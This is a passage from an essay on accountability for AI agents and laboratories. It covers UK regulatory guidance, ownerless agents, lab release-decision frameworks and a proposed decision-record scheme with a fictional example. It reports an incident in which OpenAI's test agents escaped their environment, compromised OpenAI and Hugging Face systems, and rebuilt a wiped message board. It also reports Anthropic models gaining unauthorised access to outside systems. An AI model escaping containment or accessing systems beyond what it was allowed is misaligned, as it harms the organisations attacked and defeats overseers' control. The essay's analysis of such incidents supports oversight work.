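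Firms have to manage without the framework for now. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes later guidance, under which a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built its system or bought it. Under this guidance, firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do, and consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. A lender is therefore responsible for its own agent, but it remains unclear who is responsible if the customer's agent exceeds its instructions, since the customer, the agent's maker and the lender could each blame the other two.

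### Agents that nobody owns

Some agents might have no owner who can be held accountable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died, leaving nobody to sue if it does harm. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that society could similarly give such an agent a limited legal personality, so that a court could seize its money or software. They don't think this requires anyone to believe the agent is conscious.

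This could get a victim some compensation, but it's a poor substitute for a named person. Money is only one of the things accountability is meant to provide, and an agent with an empty account can't pay. Arresting a ship also works partly because the owner comes to court to get it back. No owner would come for this agent, and somebody might be running a copy of it elsewhere. The proposal therefore suits the rare agent that has truly lost its owner. A company that could have kept its register up to date shouldn't be able to use the proposal to avoid accountability.

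### Who decides to release a model

An AI laboratory makes a few very large decisions when it releases a model, so it should be easier to name who made them. The leading laboratories have published frameworks that partly set out who makes these decisions.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision together and were to keep the board informed. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval of its response to a dangerous capability to corporate governance bodies, and gave several internal councils as examples. An outsider can work out whom to question at OpenAI or Anthropic, but at Google DeepMind would first have to find out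 which council met and who sat on it. These documents change often, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides the work more finely. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is done properly. They must also give whoever holds these responsibilities enough resources. This comes closer to what Hanley needed, because it covers more than the final signature. But the code allows a committee to hold some of these responsibilities, and companies don't have to tell the public who its members are.

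Developers can also change their commitments. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause work on a model if it could not provide the safeguards that the model's abilities required. The company then stopped promising to do this regardless of what its rivals did, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

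That argument may well be right. It was also available when Anthropic first made the promise, and anyone who had relied on the promise could do nothing about the change. Hanley's limit of 10 errors would be worthless if she could raise it to 20 on the day the auditors found 11. Organisations do have to correct mistaken rules, so the useful safeguards concern how they do it. Somebody other than the person bound by the rule should approve the change and publish the reason before the new rule is applied to a real case. Anthropic published its reasons, and its earlier policy required the board to approve changes, but the board belongs to the company that wanted to be released from the promise.

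Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way around the competitive problem. Laboratories could sign a contract containing the burdensome commitments. Like many treaties, it would take effect only once a set number had signed, so no laboratory would have to stop alone. Nobody has written such a contract, and a laboratory that might lose years of work by stopping could still withdraw.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This lets the evaluators ask well-informed questions. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, follows known steps from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything. They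 concede that such powers can go unused. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never took the strongest step available before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Three questions about OpenAI's agents

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Who was told, who could have stopped the agents, and who was accountable for their actions?

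OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody there understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI could stop the agents, and it once did so by rebuilding the service they had been using and wiping the message board on which they communicated. It then restarted the evaluations, and within days the agents had built a new board. The restart is the decision that most needs a named person accountable for it, because whoever made it knew, or could have found out, that the agents had already gone around one set of restrictions, and could have asked what would be different this time.

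OpenAI answered publicly as a company, with a technical report in August, and the evaluation group METR published a separate account. Such reports can explain an incident very well, but they are less suited to establishing whether a particular manager ignored a warning. Two inquiries into Robodebt spent years on that question.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 existing transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

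### A record of the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to start a record before acting on any consequential decision and complete it afterwards. It would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would read a summary. A record of a decision to restart tests at a fictional laboratory might look like this.

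| Part of the record | What the supervisor reads | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Logs of 40 earlier runs and the engineers' analysis | That the laboratory is withholding the evidence, why, and until when |
| Challenge | An engineer, by name, asked to cut off outside access first | That somebody challenged the decision and was overruled |
| Decision | Helen Marsh, head of evaluations, restarted the tests on 3 March | The same |
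| Reversibility | Staff can end a run in ten minutes but can't recall data that has left the building | Nothing |
| Outcome | A full account of the runs | A short account |

The record has to cover the decisions that precede a release as well as the release itself. Earlier choices, such as which evaluations the laboratory ran and which incidents it classed as minor, have made the release hard to refuse by the time the model is ready. Marsh's restart is such a decision.

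Confidentiality is the easiest objection to meet, because giving the supervisor and the public different information resolves most of it. Only the supervisor receives the engineer's name, so a junior employee can object without suffering for it. However, the public summary proposed in the last column omits whether the decision can be undone. Releasing a model whose files anyone can download can't be undone, and a laboratory could disclose this without revealing a security weakness.

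The bigger difficulty is that the supervisor doesn't exist yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories to start by publishing without waiting for a contract or a law. Until there is a supervisor, the laboratory would hold the full record, choose what to withhold and know who had objected. Outsiders could check that Marsh's name was there, but not whether the evidence supported her.

Competition is a more serious problem than the proposal suggests. A laboratory would disclose how it governs itself but not what its models can do, which is meant to ensure that the first to publish loses little. But the existence of each record would be public, so a record for the start of a large training run would reveal the schedule to rivals even if every detail were withheld. The laboratory could instead lodge a sealed and dated copy with an outside auditor and publish the summary three months later.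 Nobody could then rewrite the record after an accident, and the information would be three months old when competitors saw it. The paperwork would still be harder for small developers to afford than for large ones.

Under the proposal, a review assigning blame would judge the decision by what people knew at the time and how they treated the warnings, rather than by the outcome. That would protect Marsh if she had answered the engineer's objection in writing with a good reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. Marsh might likewise refuse to restart any test, including those that would have found a dangerous fault before release.

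Protecting people who object gives cautious employees a reason to object to everything, because an objection carries no risk for them and could save them from blame later. If Marsh receives 200 objections before each restart, she will answer them all with standard paragraphs, even the objection about outside access. Asking each objector to state what evidence would change their mind would reduce the number of objections and give Marsh something specific to check before she restarts the tests.
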